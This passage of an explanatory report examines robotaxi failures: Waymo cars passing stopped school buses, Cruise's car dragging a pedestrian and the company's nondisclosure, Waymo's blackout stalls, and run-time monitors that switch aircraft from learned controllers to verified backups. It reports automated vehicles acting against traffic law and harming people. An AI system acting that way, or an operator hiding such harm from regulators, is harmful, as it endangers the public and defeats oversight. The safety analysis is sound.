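The violations continued. On December 1, a Waymo car passed a bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute while it was stopped, the police chief said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. Early that month, the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two of its cars, and then recorded two or three more violations. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* counted 24 violations in total by mid-January 2026. The NTSB, which had investigated the Tempe crash,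 opened its own inquiry that month and later added a March 25 incident to it, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*.

### Why a waiting car set off again

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to features that keep its cars from obstructing "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. These features had not caused the problem before a software release on August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the release, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and move the car forward to clear the path, even though the bus had stopped to let children on or off.

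Waymo's engineers had given the car one rule to stay stopped for a school bus and another to avoid obstructing it. They ranked the second above the first, and the new prediction method triggered it at the wrong time. The car began to yield to the bus and then drove on, having "reasoned that it should proceed", according to Waymo's filing. That sounds like insubordination because the car acted against its duty to stay, but it was following the ranking its engineers had written. The repair reversed that ranking. Judged by Waymo's internal specification alone, the failure might be a specification gap, because the ranking was wrong, but traffic law clearly required the car to stay.

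This explanation probably doesn't account for all the violations. Waymo linked it to 12 citations for events between September 25 and November 14, while Austin alone had counted 19 violations by then. It also concerns cars that were stopping or had stopped, but some never stopped, according to the district's transport director and the videos that NewsNation describes.

### January 12, 2026

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the clearest account of a single violation. At about 7:55 a.m. on a clear, dry morning, a bus stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin, an undivided road with two through-lanes each way. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car was coming the other way.

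1. The Waymo car stopped. It was the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it, travelling in the same direction as the bus.
3. The Waymo car sent a prompt to remote assistance, staff who give driverless cars information or advice from a distance. The prompt read "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed the bus, this time in the lane next to the Waymo car.
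5. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed.

Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers. Nobody hit anyone.

The car's conduct was close to the opposite of insubordination. It first obeyed the traffic rule, then asked a person whose job was to answer such questions whether the bus's signals were active, and acted on the answer. If the signals had been off, driving on would have been lawful. An insubordinate car would have driven on even though it had detected the active signals or been ordered to wait.

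The robotaxi still broke the law, because the law depends on whether the bus is displaying its signals, not on what a remote agent in Michigan says about them. Like the refund agent whose policy service reported the wrong limit, the driving software arguably kept its narrow contract, if that contract allowed it to rely on the remote agent, but Waymo's service as a whole did not keep its contract.

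NHTSA drew the system's boundary in the same place. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a list of questions sent to Waymo that December, defines the system under investigation as everything "on or off the vehicle" that contributes to automated driving, which includes remote staff and their screens as well as cameras. NHTSA asks Waymo what criteria the car or the remote agent uses to decide that the car may pass a stopped bus. If a company could exclude remote assistance from the system, it could blame an employee for every wrong answer, much as Uber's operator took the blame in Tempe.

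The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the NTSB's findings. The NTSB had established that the agent gave a wrong answer but had not determined a probable cause. As of September 2026, its account was still preliminary, and it had not explained what the agent could see, how long the agent had to answer, or why the car's software treated a one-word answer as enough. The safety researcher Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

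### When the sensors and the human disagree

The car had presumably stopped because its sensors gave it some evidence that the bus was loading. A better design would weigh that evidence against the agent's reply instead of letting the reply override it.

Suppose the sensors put the probability of active signals at 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that remote agents answer this question wrongly one time in a hundred, whichever way the truth lies. A "No" then multiplies the odds by 0.01/0.99, giving about 0.04, so there is still roughly a 4% chance that children are getting on or off. Whether that is low enough depends on the costs. If *W* is the cost of waiting needlessly and *H* is the expected cost of passing a loading bus, the car should go only if the probability of active signals is below

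*W* / (*W* + *H*).

If passing a loading bus is 100 times as bad as a pointless wait, the threshold is about 1%, and the car should keep waiting despite the "No". If agents are wrong only once in a thousand answers, the remaining chance falls to 0.4% and the car can go. These numbers are made up, but the calculation shows that a designer must know how often agents are wrong to decide how far to trust them.

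In February 2026, US senator Ed Markey sent Waymo and six other operators 14 questions about remote assistance. His office reported that all seven refused to disclose even how often remote staff intervene.

Some simpler safeguards don't need a precise error rate. The car could become more cautious on one agent's word but require a second agent's agreement before driving past a possible school bus. It could also keep checking for a stop arm after the reply and stop again if it saw one. Or it could wait for the bus to leave, since a loading stop is usually short. Each of these would let the car decline to act on a remote answer, which is the kind of refusal Briggs and Scheutz wanted from their robot at the edge of the table.

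Always trusting the sensors instead would be no better. Cars ask for help because their perception is sometimes wrong, and a car that can't accept a correction might sit behind a parked bus whose lights are off until someone comes to retrieve the car. Waiting also has drawbacks, which grow when many cars need help at once, as they did during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025.

### A ticket for one driver, a defect for a fleet

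The five human drivers on East Oltorf Street broke the same law as the Waymo car, and the district initially handles violations caught on camera the same way for both. Under a city ordinance, it mails the violation to the vehicle's registered owner, which for a robotaxi is Waymo LLC, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Waymo also owns the automated driving system, and a 2017 Texas statute treats that system's owner as the vehicle's operator when judging whether a car with nobody driving obeyed traffic rules.

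A robotaxi's offence is evidence about every car running the same software, whereas a driver's offence is evidence about one person, whose behaviour punishment is supposed to change. Waymo estimated in its filing that 100% of the 3,067 vehicles had the defect. A recall suits this kind of offence better than a fine does, because it requires the company to name a cause and repair the whole fleet. The fines are also too small to matter much to Waymo. The Austin tickets were for $300 each, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so 24 of them would come to $7,200.

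But treating violations only as defects leaves out the loss of a licence, the penalty that matters most to a bad human driver. Koopman writes that a person who broke school-bus rules dozens of times would probably have lost their licence, while Texas did not visibly restrict Waymo's permission to drive. He suggests a points system for automated drivers that would eventually force a company to take its cars off the road, or to keep them out of the conditions in which they repeatedly break the rules.

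Under California's Assembly Bill 1777, which took effect in July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer. Unlike a human driver's ticket, the notice carries no set fine, but the manufacturer must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which grants the manufacturer's permits and can restrict its fleet.

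None of these procedures requires proof that the car was defiant. A camera ticket can be issued regardless of what the driver knew, and a recall depends only on whether the vehicles have a safety defect. The fact that a robotaxi "broke the law" therefore doesn't show that it disobeyed.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo has never denied that its cars passed the buses, but it argues that they are safer than human drivers. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* that the company was confident its cars were safer than human drivers around school buses, and that none of the incidents involved a collision. For its driving in general, the company reports 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries in the cities where it operates. WBHM's *Waymo will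 recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* notes that independent analyses support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer overall.

Waymo's general record is impressive, but it can't settle the narrower claim about school buses. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at obeying school-bus rules, but the public figures don't settle the question either. According to NewsNation, when the Austin district's count for Waymo stood at 19, it had mailed more than 6,700 citations to drivers of all kinds since August 2025, so Waymo's share was about one in 350. Waymo's cars were worse than average if they made up a smaller share than that of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. The recalled fleet numbered only 3,067 across all of Waymo's cities, which suggests a small share, but a robotaxi also spends far more of the day driving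 than a private car does. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, a figure needed to work out a rate.

A reader replying to Koopman argued that if driverless cars prevent many deaths and injuries overall, it may be worth accepting that they do worse in a few rare situations. This is a serious argument against the district's demand, which would have taken the cars off the road for over eight hours each school day and shifted some of their trips to human drivers. It is weaker against the smaller measures Koopman mentions, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or routing them away from buses whose positions parents can already follow in an app.

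Waymo has limited its service for other defects. According to NHTSA, it tightened its weather restrictions in 2026 after finding that its cars might drive into floodwater. It also restricted freeway driving that year because its cars might enter closed construction zones. It had not finished a repair in either case, whereas in November 2025 it believed it had already fixed the school-bus problem.

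### Whether the fix held

The district's first complaint about the fix, made in its letter, is that five violations came after Waymo wrote on November 5 to say that updates were in place. Waymo's assurance was premature, because it didn't finish updating the fleet until November 17. The district's videos of the 19 violations end on November 14, so some of those five cars may still have been running the old software, and the violations don't show that the new software failed.

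On November 9, 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query, an inquiry into whether a past recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported the repair complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

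Both statements can be true. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the repair, while NHTSA's investigation ran for almost a year after it, so most incidents could have come after the repair even if the rate fell. Some violations could also have gone uncited. The months since March include a school summer holiday, and although every bus in Austin has cameras, a citation elsewhere may depend on a passer-by filming the car. The rate can't be checked because NHTSA has kept its total count confidential.

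The January 12 incident also shows how the repair could have worked as intended without ending the violations. The new software was meant to keep a car from moving off to get out of a bus's way. The car on East Oltorf Street moved off because an agent told it that no school bus with active signals was there. If many of the later incidents also began with a wrong answer from remote assistance, Waymo repaired the defect it described but left another in place. NHTSA's query is meant to determine what caused the later incidents.

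## When the safe stop does harm: San Francisco in 2023 and 2025

A robotaxi that cannot continue its trip should bring itself to a minimal risk condition, which usually means a stop. Robotaxis in San Francisco twice did harm while carrying out a fallback. In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian and stopped. It should have stayed there, but it pulled over with her trapped underneath. In December 2025, during a power cut, many Waymo cars waited at dark traffic lights for human help when they should have moved, and they blocked buses, fire engines and an ambulance.

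A fallback is safe only under certain conditions. In both cases, the event that triggered the fallback also took the car outside those conditions.

### Minimal compared with what?

J3016, the document from the engineering society SAE International that defines the levels of driving automation, allows the way a car reaches a minimal risk condition to vary with the failure, the operating domain and the circumstances. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, objects in an essay for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that this lets a system's own weaknesses lower the standard it has to meet. He proposes splitting the term in two. The *attainable* condition is the best the car can reach given the limits of its driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The *expected* condition is what it should reach given only the limits of the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings.

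| What happens | Attainable | Expected | Has the driving system failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | stop in the lane | stop in the lane | no |
| A blizzard or crash blocks a narrow road | stop in the lane | stop in the lane | no |
| A deer destroys the sensors needed to find a clear path to the shoulder | stop in the lane | stop on the shoulder | yes |

Smith argues that without this distinction, Level 4 automation becomes a tautology. If the minimal risk condition is whatever a system can manage, any system that reliably stops achieves it, and nothing separates Level 4 from Level 3, where a human has to take over. He would therefore require the car, at minimum, to stop outside the active travel lanes unless the vehicle or the surroundings prevent it. He admits that the line between the driving system and the vehicle can be hard to draw. A brake actuator,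 for example, might belong to either.

The definition is also vague about whose risk the stop should reduce. J3016 refers to the risk of a crash, but a car stopped in front of an ambulance may be very unlikely to crash, while the patient waiting for the ambulance is at risk. The definition also describes an end state without specifying how the car may get there. The Cruise car did much of its harm on the way to its minimal risk condition.

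### Twenty feet: the Cruise collision

Cruise commissioned two reviews of the collision, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's conduct and one by the engineering firm Exponent on the technical causes. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the reviews into one timeline. He advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible, so admissions about the car deserve more weight than excuses for it.

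At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, the empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. The times below are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | A pedestrian entered the crosswalk beyond the junction, against the signal. The Cruise car predicted that she would clear its lane and kept accelerating. |
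| −4.7 | She stopped in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph. |
| −0.8 | She entered the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
| 0 | The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph. Its software classified the collision as a side impact. |
| 0.2 | Its left front wheel ran over her. |
| 1.78 | The car stopped. |
| 1.83 | It began to pull over, dragging her. |
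| 5.8 | The software registered wheel slip, caused by her legs, and began slowing the car. |
| 8.8 | The car came to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. |

The pedestrian survived with serious injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled. Exponent found that the Cruise car would have missed her if it had begun braking as soon as she entered its lane. Without the wheel slip, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

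According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, Cruise's collision software could either pull the car out of traffic or keep it where it was. On October 2, 2023, it pulled the car out of traffic when it should have kept it still. Carrier Management (2024) lists three errors that Exponent identified: the software did not detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's position.

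The wider specification given earlier required a car to detect when its normal assumptions (A) had failed and then fall back. The fallback needs assumptions too. If F stands for these, its contract is

(not A and F) ⇒ safe state.

For Cruise's pull-over, F included a correct classification of the collision, a correct position on the map, and nobody under the car. A collision makes each of these less likely. The pedestrian was so close that the car's own body largely hid her from its lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance, and the software had lost track of her before the impact. A designer therefore needs to know how often F fails *after a collision*. That rate could be far higher than in ordinary driving, so even ten thousand successful pull-overs on quiet streets would provide very little evidence about it.

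Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so this was what ISO calls a functional insufficiency. It wasn't insubordination either, because the car carried out the response its software had selected and nobody had told it to stay still. A camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them as part of a person. The system therefore had the data but did not represent that someone was under the car. Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

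Remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, about three seconds after it first stopped. They recalled seeing the pedestrian flung onto the hood, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after any collision. A ten-second pause would have given the staff a chance to stop the manoeuvre, though they would still have had to understand what they were seeing.

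Cruise's car waited a twentieth of a second. Koopman suspects that the company was trying to avoid blocking traffic, after intense criticism of stranded Cruise cars. That August, Cruise had agreed to halve its fleet after its cars blocked emergency responders, froze at intersections and collided with a fire truck, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). If Koopman is right, Cruise's effort to keep its cars from blocking traffic helped to produce a worse fallback.

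### What followed from the crash and what from the silence

By 3:45 the next morning, someone had posted in Cruise's crisis channel that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. Koopman reports that more than 100 people at Cruise, including its chief executive, knew this before the company briefed regulators and journalists. Cruise showed city officials the full video and discussed the dragging with them, but it showed journalists a version that ended at the impact and left the dragging out of two written reports to NHTSA. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel attributed this partly to a poor internet connection during Cruise's meeting with the DMV and partly to Cruise's failure to raise the subject.

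Cruise recalled 950 driving systems because, according to NHTSA, the collision software could "improperly cause the vehicle to attempt to move" to the roadside after a crash. Cruise would have needed to fix this even if it had been completely honest.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and Cruise's statement says the order cited the failure to disclose as one of its grounds. Koopman thinks that failure was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down its operations. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise never regained its driverless permit, and General Motors stopped funding the service in 2024. How much General Motors knew is unclear, because the Quinn Emanuel report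 doesn't cover the parent company's internal discussions (Smith, 2024).

The company's fate is therefore a poor measure of how bad its engineering was. A candid company with the same software might have kept its permit, even though its cars would have been just as dangerous.

### Dark signals and a queue for human help

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo had planned for this. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But sometimes a car requested confirmation from a remote agent before proceeding, and it waited until it received an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

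The timeline below combines Waymo's (2026) answers to the California Public Utilities Commission, which authorises paid robotaxi services, with the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic signals went dark. |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reached the substation that had caused the outage and had to move a Waymo car that was in the way. |
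| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo began calling cars back because its own facilities were losing power. |
| 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation began to exceed their usual volume markedly, and answers slowed. |
| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers sent out an ambulance. A disabled Waymo car blocked it, and it arrived 40 minutes late. |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspended its service. |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city received more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day. |

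Suspending the service stopped new trips, but the cars still had to park or return to a depot. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos were crowding the intersection outside his apartment and his Uber driver had to swerve through them to pick him up.

Waymo's cars logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the Commission's definition, they could not proceed without outside help. Waymo had 829 cars in the area at some point during those eleven hours. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or first responders had to retrieve it. Waymo says the total overstates the problem with dark signals because it includes stops caused by ordinary congestion. The city identified 42 separate incidents, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but says it missed many because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. The number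 of stops that seriously obstructed someone is presumably between 42 and 1,593.

The city's dispatchers also had trouble reaching Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. During an earlier emergency, in June 2025, five calls had brought no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo. The cars and the people trying to move them were thus waiting in separate queues for Waymo's staff.

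### Why a larger fleet gets stuck more easily

Suppose 300 cars are driving in a blacked-out area, and each sends a request after every five minutes of driving. Twenty remote agents take 30 seconds over each request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. With every car moving, 60 requests would arrive each minute, and a backlog would build up. It would stop growing once so many cars were waiting that the others sent only 40 requests a minute. If *N* is the number of cars, *C* the number of requests the agents can answer per minute, and *T* the minutes of driving between requests, the number of waiting cars settles at about

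*W* = *N* − *CT*, whenever *N* is larger than *CT*.

In this example, 300 − 40 × 5 = 100 cars are waiting, each for *W*/*C* = 2.5 minutes. If the company doubles its fleet to 600 without hiring more agents, 400 cars wait for ten minutes each. The number of moving cars stays at 200, so every additional car only adds to the obstruction.

These figures are invented, and the real situation was probably worse in one respect. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed in the images from that Saturday that some robotaxis were blocking others. A boxed-in car can't move even when an agent permits it to proceed, so somebody has to free the cars in the right order. A rule that works for any one car can fail for the fleet, and Smith suggests that freeing the cars in order may be difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

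Before Waymo explained the delays, Smith offered two other possibilities. One was that the cars had lost contact with the remote staff, since the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported. In the formula, a complete loss of contact makes *C* zero, and eventually every car that needs an answer stands still. The other was that the cars' software had rejected every suggestion the agents made. That would have looked much more like disobedience, although software that rejects an unsafe suggestion may be doing what its designers wanted. Waymo attributed the delays to the backlog. On that account, the cars obeyed their instruction to wait, and the specification gap was that they had no adequate alternative when the answer took too long.

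Smith also questions whether a car that waits in an active lane, where a human driver would not, should count as Level 4. A dark traffic light does not physically prevent a car from crossing a junction or pulling over. Under his test, then, a car that stopped in the lane only because it needed an answer fell short of the expected condition, unlike a car that could not reach the kerb because of gridlock.

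### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo made two main technical changes. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so staff can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. This raises *T* in the formula. If the cars in the example drove for ten minutes between requests, a fleet of 300 would have no lasting backlog, but a fleet of 600 would still have about 200 cars waiting.

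At a hearing on January 9, 2026, Waymo cited trade secrets in declining to tell the Commission how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the total three weeks later. In February, the city still lacked access to detailed records of where the cars had stopped and for how long, which it would need to plan for the next emergency.

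In April 2026 the California DMV adopted new rules for driverless cars, several of which bear directly on what went wrong in December (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and must direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. The DMV can also now limit the size of a company's fleet; before, it could only suspend or revoke the permit.

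Manufacturers must also report each "vehicle immobilization", including whether several of their cars were stuck at once and whether any blocked an emergency vehicle. But the California State Assembly briefing defines the term as a stop in an active lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or a human drives it. More than 1,500 of Waymo's 1,593 stops ended when the car drove on by itself, so the new reports would have left them out, including most of the cars that were waiting for an answer.

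The California Public Utilities Commission has not made a finding about the outage in its decisions on Waymo's expansion. San Diego's transit agency cited the outage when it objected to the expansion, fearing that stalled cars would block its buses and trolleys. In the Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), dated August 14, staff ruled that the objection was outside the scope of their review. They asked Waymo to describe its procedures for major disruptions, found the answer responsive, and approved the expansion. They left wider policy to a continuing rulemaking, and the safety of the cars on the road to the DMV. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV restricted Waymo in November, but over freeway construction zones.

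### When to wait and when to move

The two incidents seem to call for opposite repairs. Cruise's car should have waited for a human, while Waymo's cars depended too heavily on humans who were busy. The right repair depends partly on how much harm waiting does. After a collision, moving the car can turn a survivable injury into a fatal one, and staying put for ten seconds usually does little harm. At a dark junction, moving is less dangerous if the car can detect a clear path, and more people suffer the longer it blocks the road.

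Another difference is that collisions usually happen to one car at a time, while a power cut affects hundreds at once. A remote centre can answer each collision immediately, so it would make sense to put collisions at the front of the queue and give a car at a dark signal a time limit, after which it proceeds cautiously or pulls over without an answer. This reasoning could fail in an earthquake, which might cause many collisions at once and also cut the network. A car that has hit something and cannot reach anyone should probably stay where it is, even if it blocks a lane, unless its sensors can confirm that nobody is underneath or beside it.

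Companies can test for these situations, but only if they recreate the conditions that trigger the fallback. For Cruise, that would have meant testing its pull-over with a dummy under the car. Some Cruise staff said it was "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical" to expect the car to have tracked the pedestrian through such a collision. For Waymo, it would mean simulating an entire fleet's requests during a citywide outage, with a realistic number of agents and some cars blocking each other. Testing a single car would not reveal that problem. San Francisco has asked regulators to require emergency plans that companies rehearse with local agencies and update as their fleets grow.

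A rehearsal also needs to cover more than the last emergency, since better information about blackouts would not help with a flood. During the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, Waymo's cars contributed to gridlock, and the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November the cars caused traffic jams again when they could not get through flooded streets, and Waymo paused its service in the city (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

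Koopman argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, and that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging. Putting a person in every car would also end the queue for remote help, because each car would have its own helper. But that would remove much of the commercial reason for a driverless taxi, so companies that choose remote help need to work out how many cars their staff can rescue at once.

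## Switching from a learned controller to a simpler one: run-time assurance in aircraft

Aircraft engineers use run-time assurance to fly with a controller whose behaviour nobody can fully specify. A simpler program monitors the aircraft and switches to a backup before the aircraft reaches a state from which the backup could not recover. This works without anyone knowing why the controller misbehaved, but it requires a backup that is safe when it takes over. Cruise's pull-over did not meet that requirement.

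### The Simplex architecture

According to Crenshaw (2008), Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" described the usual design, the Simplex architecture. Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, supervised Crenshaw's dissertation. A high-performance controller runs the system under normal conditions. It may be a neural network, and nobody has to trust it. A backup controller performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to verify. A decision module monitors the system and determines which controller's commands take effect.

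The reliability comes from the simple core, not from having two different designs, as Foo points out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's paper. Two complex controllers could share a flaw. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which runs a complex controller alongside a secondary one that uses the control laws of the older 747.

Deciding when to switch is difficult because the safety of a steering command depends on where it will take the aircraft and what the backup could still do from there. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes two sets of states. The *admissible* states satisfy every safety limit. The *recoverable* set, R, lies inside the admissible set, and if the backup takes over anywhere in R, it keeps the system in R from then on. An aircraft can be within its permitted distance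 of the centreline but outside R if it is moving outwards too fast for the backup to turn it in time.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes two ways to apply this. Engineers can calculate R in advance, for example as all states *x* with *x*ᵀ*Px* < 1, where *x* lists quantities such as position and speed, and the matrix *P* depends on the backup's settings. Alternatively, the decision module can predict whether the backup could still recover if the complex controller stayed in charge for one more interval. It allows the command only if the backup could.

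### When the switch must fire

Suppose a learned controller is steering a taxiing aircraft, which must stay within 10 m of the centreline. It can drift sideways at up to 1.5 m/s. The monitor takes 2 seconds to detect a problem and hand over control, and the aircraft then moves another 2 m outwards before the backup corrects its course.

| Boundary | Distance from centreline | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
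| Permitted deviation | 10 m | given |
| Last point at which the backup can take over | 8 m | 10 − 2 |
| Point at which the switch must fire | 5 m | 8 − (1.5 × 2) |

The switch must therefore fire by 10 − 3 − 2 = 5 m. If it fired at 6 m, the aircraft could reach 11 m even if every component worked as designed. If the position estimate could also be wrong by 1 m, the switch would have to fire at a measured 4 m.

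Switching early will often interrupt a controller that was about to correct itself. Taxiing more slowly allows a later switch. At half the speed and the same angle to the centreline, the aircraft drifts at 0.75 m/s, or only 1.5 m during the handover. If the backup brakes to a stop, the 2 m falls to 0.5 m, because braking distance is proportional to the square of speed. The switch can then be delayed until the aircraft is 8 m from the centreline.

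Real aircraft have many more variables than one distance, and their recoverable sets are hard to calculate. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the description of the recoverable set constrains any safe switching rule. If engineers can prove recovery only from a small region, the system has to switch early, even when the backup could have recovered from a much larger one.

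Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replaced the advance proof with checks during operation, so the backup itself can be a neural network. In their simulations of groups of F-16 aircraft, neural networks provably avoided collisions even though the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the general idea that the system can always return to the last trajectory it found safe. The checks still rely on an accurate model of how the aircraft moves.

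### Proving the network safe in advance: ACAS Xu

Monitoring would matter less if engineers could prove that the learned controller was safe. Researchers have worked extensively on such proofs for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. It gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design looks these up in tables that take over 2 GB, too much for older avionics. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes a proposal to replace the tables with 45 neural networks that take about 3 MB.

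This is an unusually favourable case for a proof, because the tables specify what the networks should output and each network has only five inputs and 300 hidden nodes. Even so, the safety proofs in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) cover only part of the input space, made up of 177 regions. They show that the network never gives a wrong advisory in 125 of these regions, but rule out only particular wrong advisories in the other 52.

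A correct response to each input still would not guarantee that two aircraft stay apart, because that depends on the sequence of advisories and on how both aircraft move between them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole sequence and found that the prototype was unsafe. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with each advisory and an intruder that flies in a straight line. These assumptions favour the system, so they make the finding of danger more convincing, though they would weaken a proof of safety.

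The finding applies to one early prototype. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) verified the full sequence for two notional systems inspired by early members of the ACAS X family. Proof is therefore possible for some small networks, but a network that interprets camera images is much harder to verify because nobody has a table of the correct output for every possible image.

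### TaxiNet and its monitors

Boeing's experimental TaxiNet is a network of this harder kind. It uses images from a camera on the aircraft's wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and its heading error. A conventional controller then turns these estimates into steering commands. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a taxiing network of this design with about 100 layers and over two million parameters.

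Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). For that study, a team from Berkeley ran TaxiNet in a flight simulator for 30 seconds at a time, varying the time of day and the aircraft's starting position and direction. *SAVER* (2024) added random noise to every pixel and started the aircraft 5 m from the centreline with a heading error of 10 degrees. After 100 m of taxiing, the aircraft was less than 90% likely to be within 1 m of the centreline.

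An aircraft that strays 2 m from the centreline breaches Boeing's requirement but may be in no danger, because a runway is much wider than that. A designer can therefore leave accuracy to the network and have the monitor enforce only the wider limit.

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a system that switches from a learned controller to a simpler one, which the avionics company Collins Aerospace built for a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. Three monitors estimate the aircraft's position without using the neural network. One integrates the GPS velocity, another finds the runway centreline by conventional edge and pattern detection, and a third uses inertial measurements of acceleration. The software selects the estimate with the highest confidence, then tells the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens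 the stopping distance and gives the estimates time to improve, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

The Collins team deliberately trained a network badly, using only morning images, and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. It did the same when a network trained only on afternoon images ran at noon. These demonstrations show that the design can work, but Cofer reports no failure rates, so they don't show how reliably it works.

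Tests on real aircraft have kept pilots as an additional safeguard. Boeing (2025) used a Cessna Caravan at a NASA facility in California to test a system that receives taxi instructions digitally and can steer the aircraft from the gate to the runway. The pilots monitored the system but were largely hands-off. Boeing was still analysing the results that June. Warwick, in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, reports that Boeing has also demonstrated machine-learning taxi systems in a project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), to help establish what regulators should require.

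### What the ASTM standard requires

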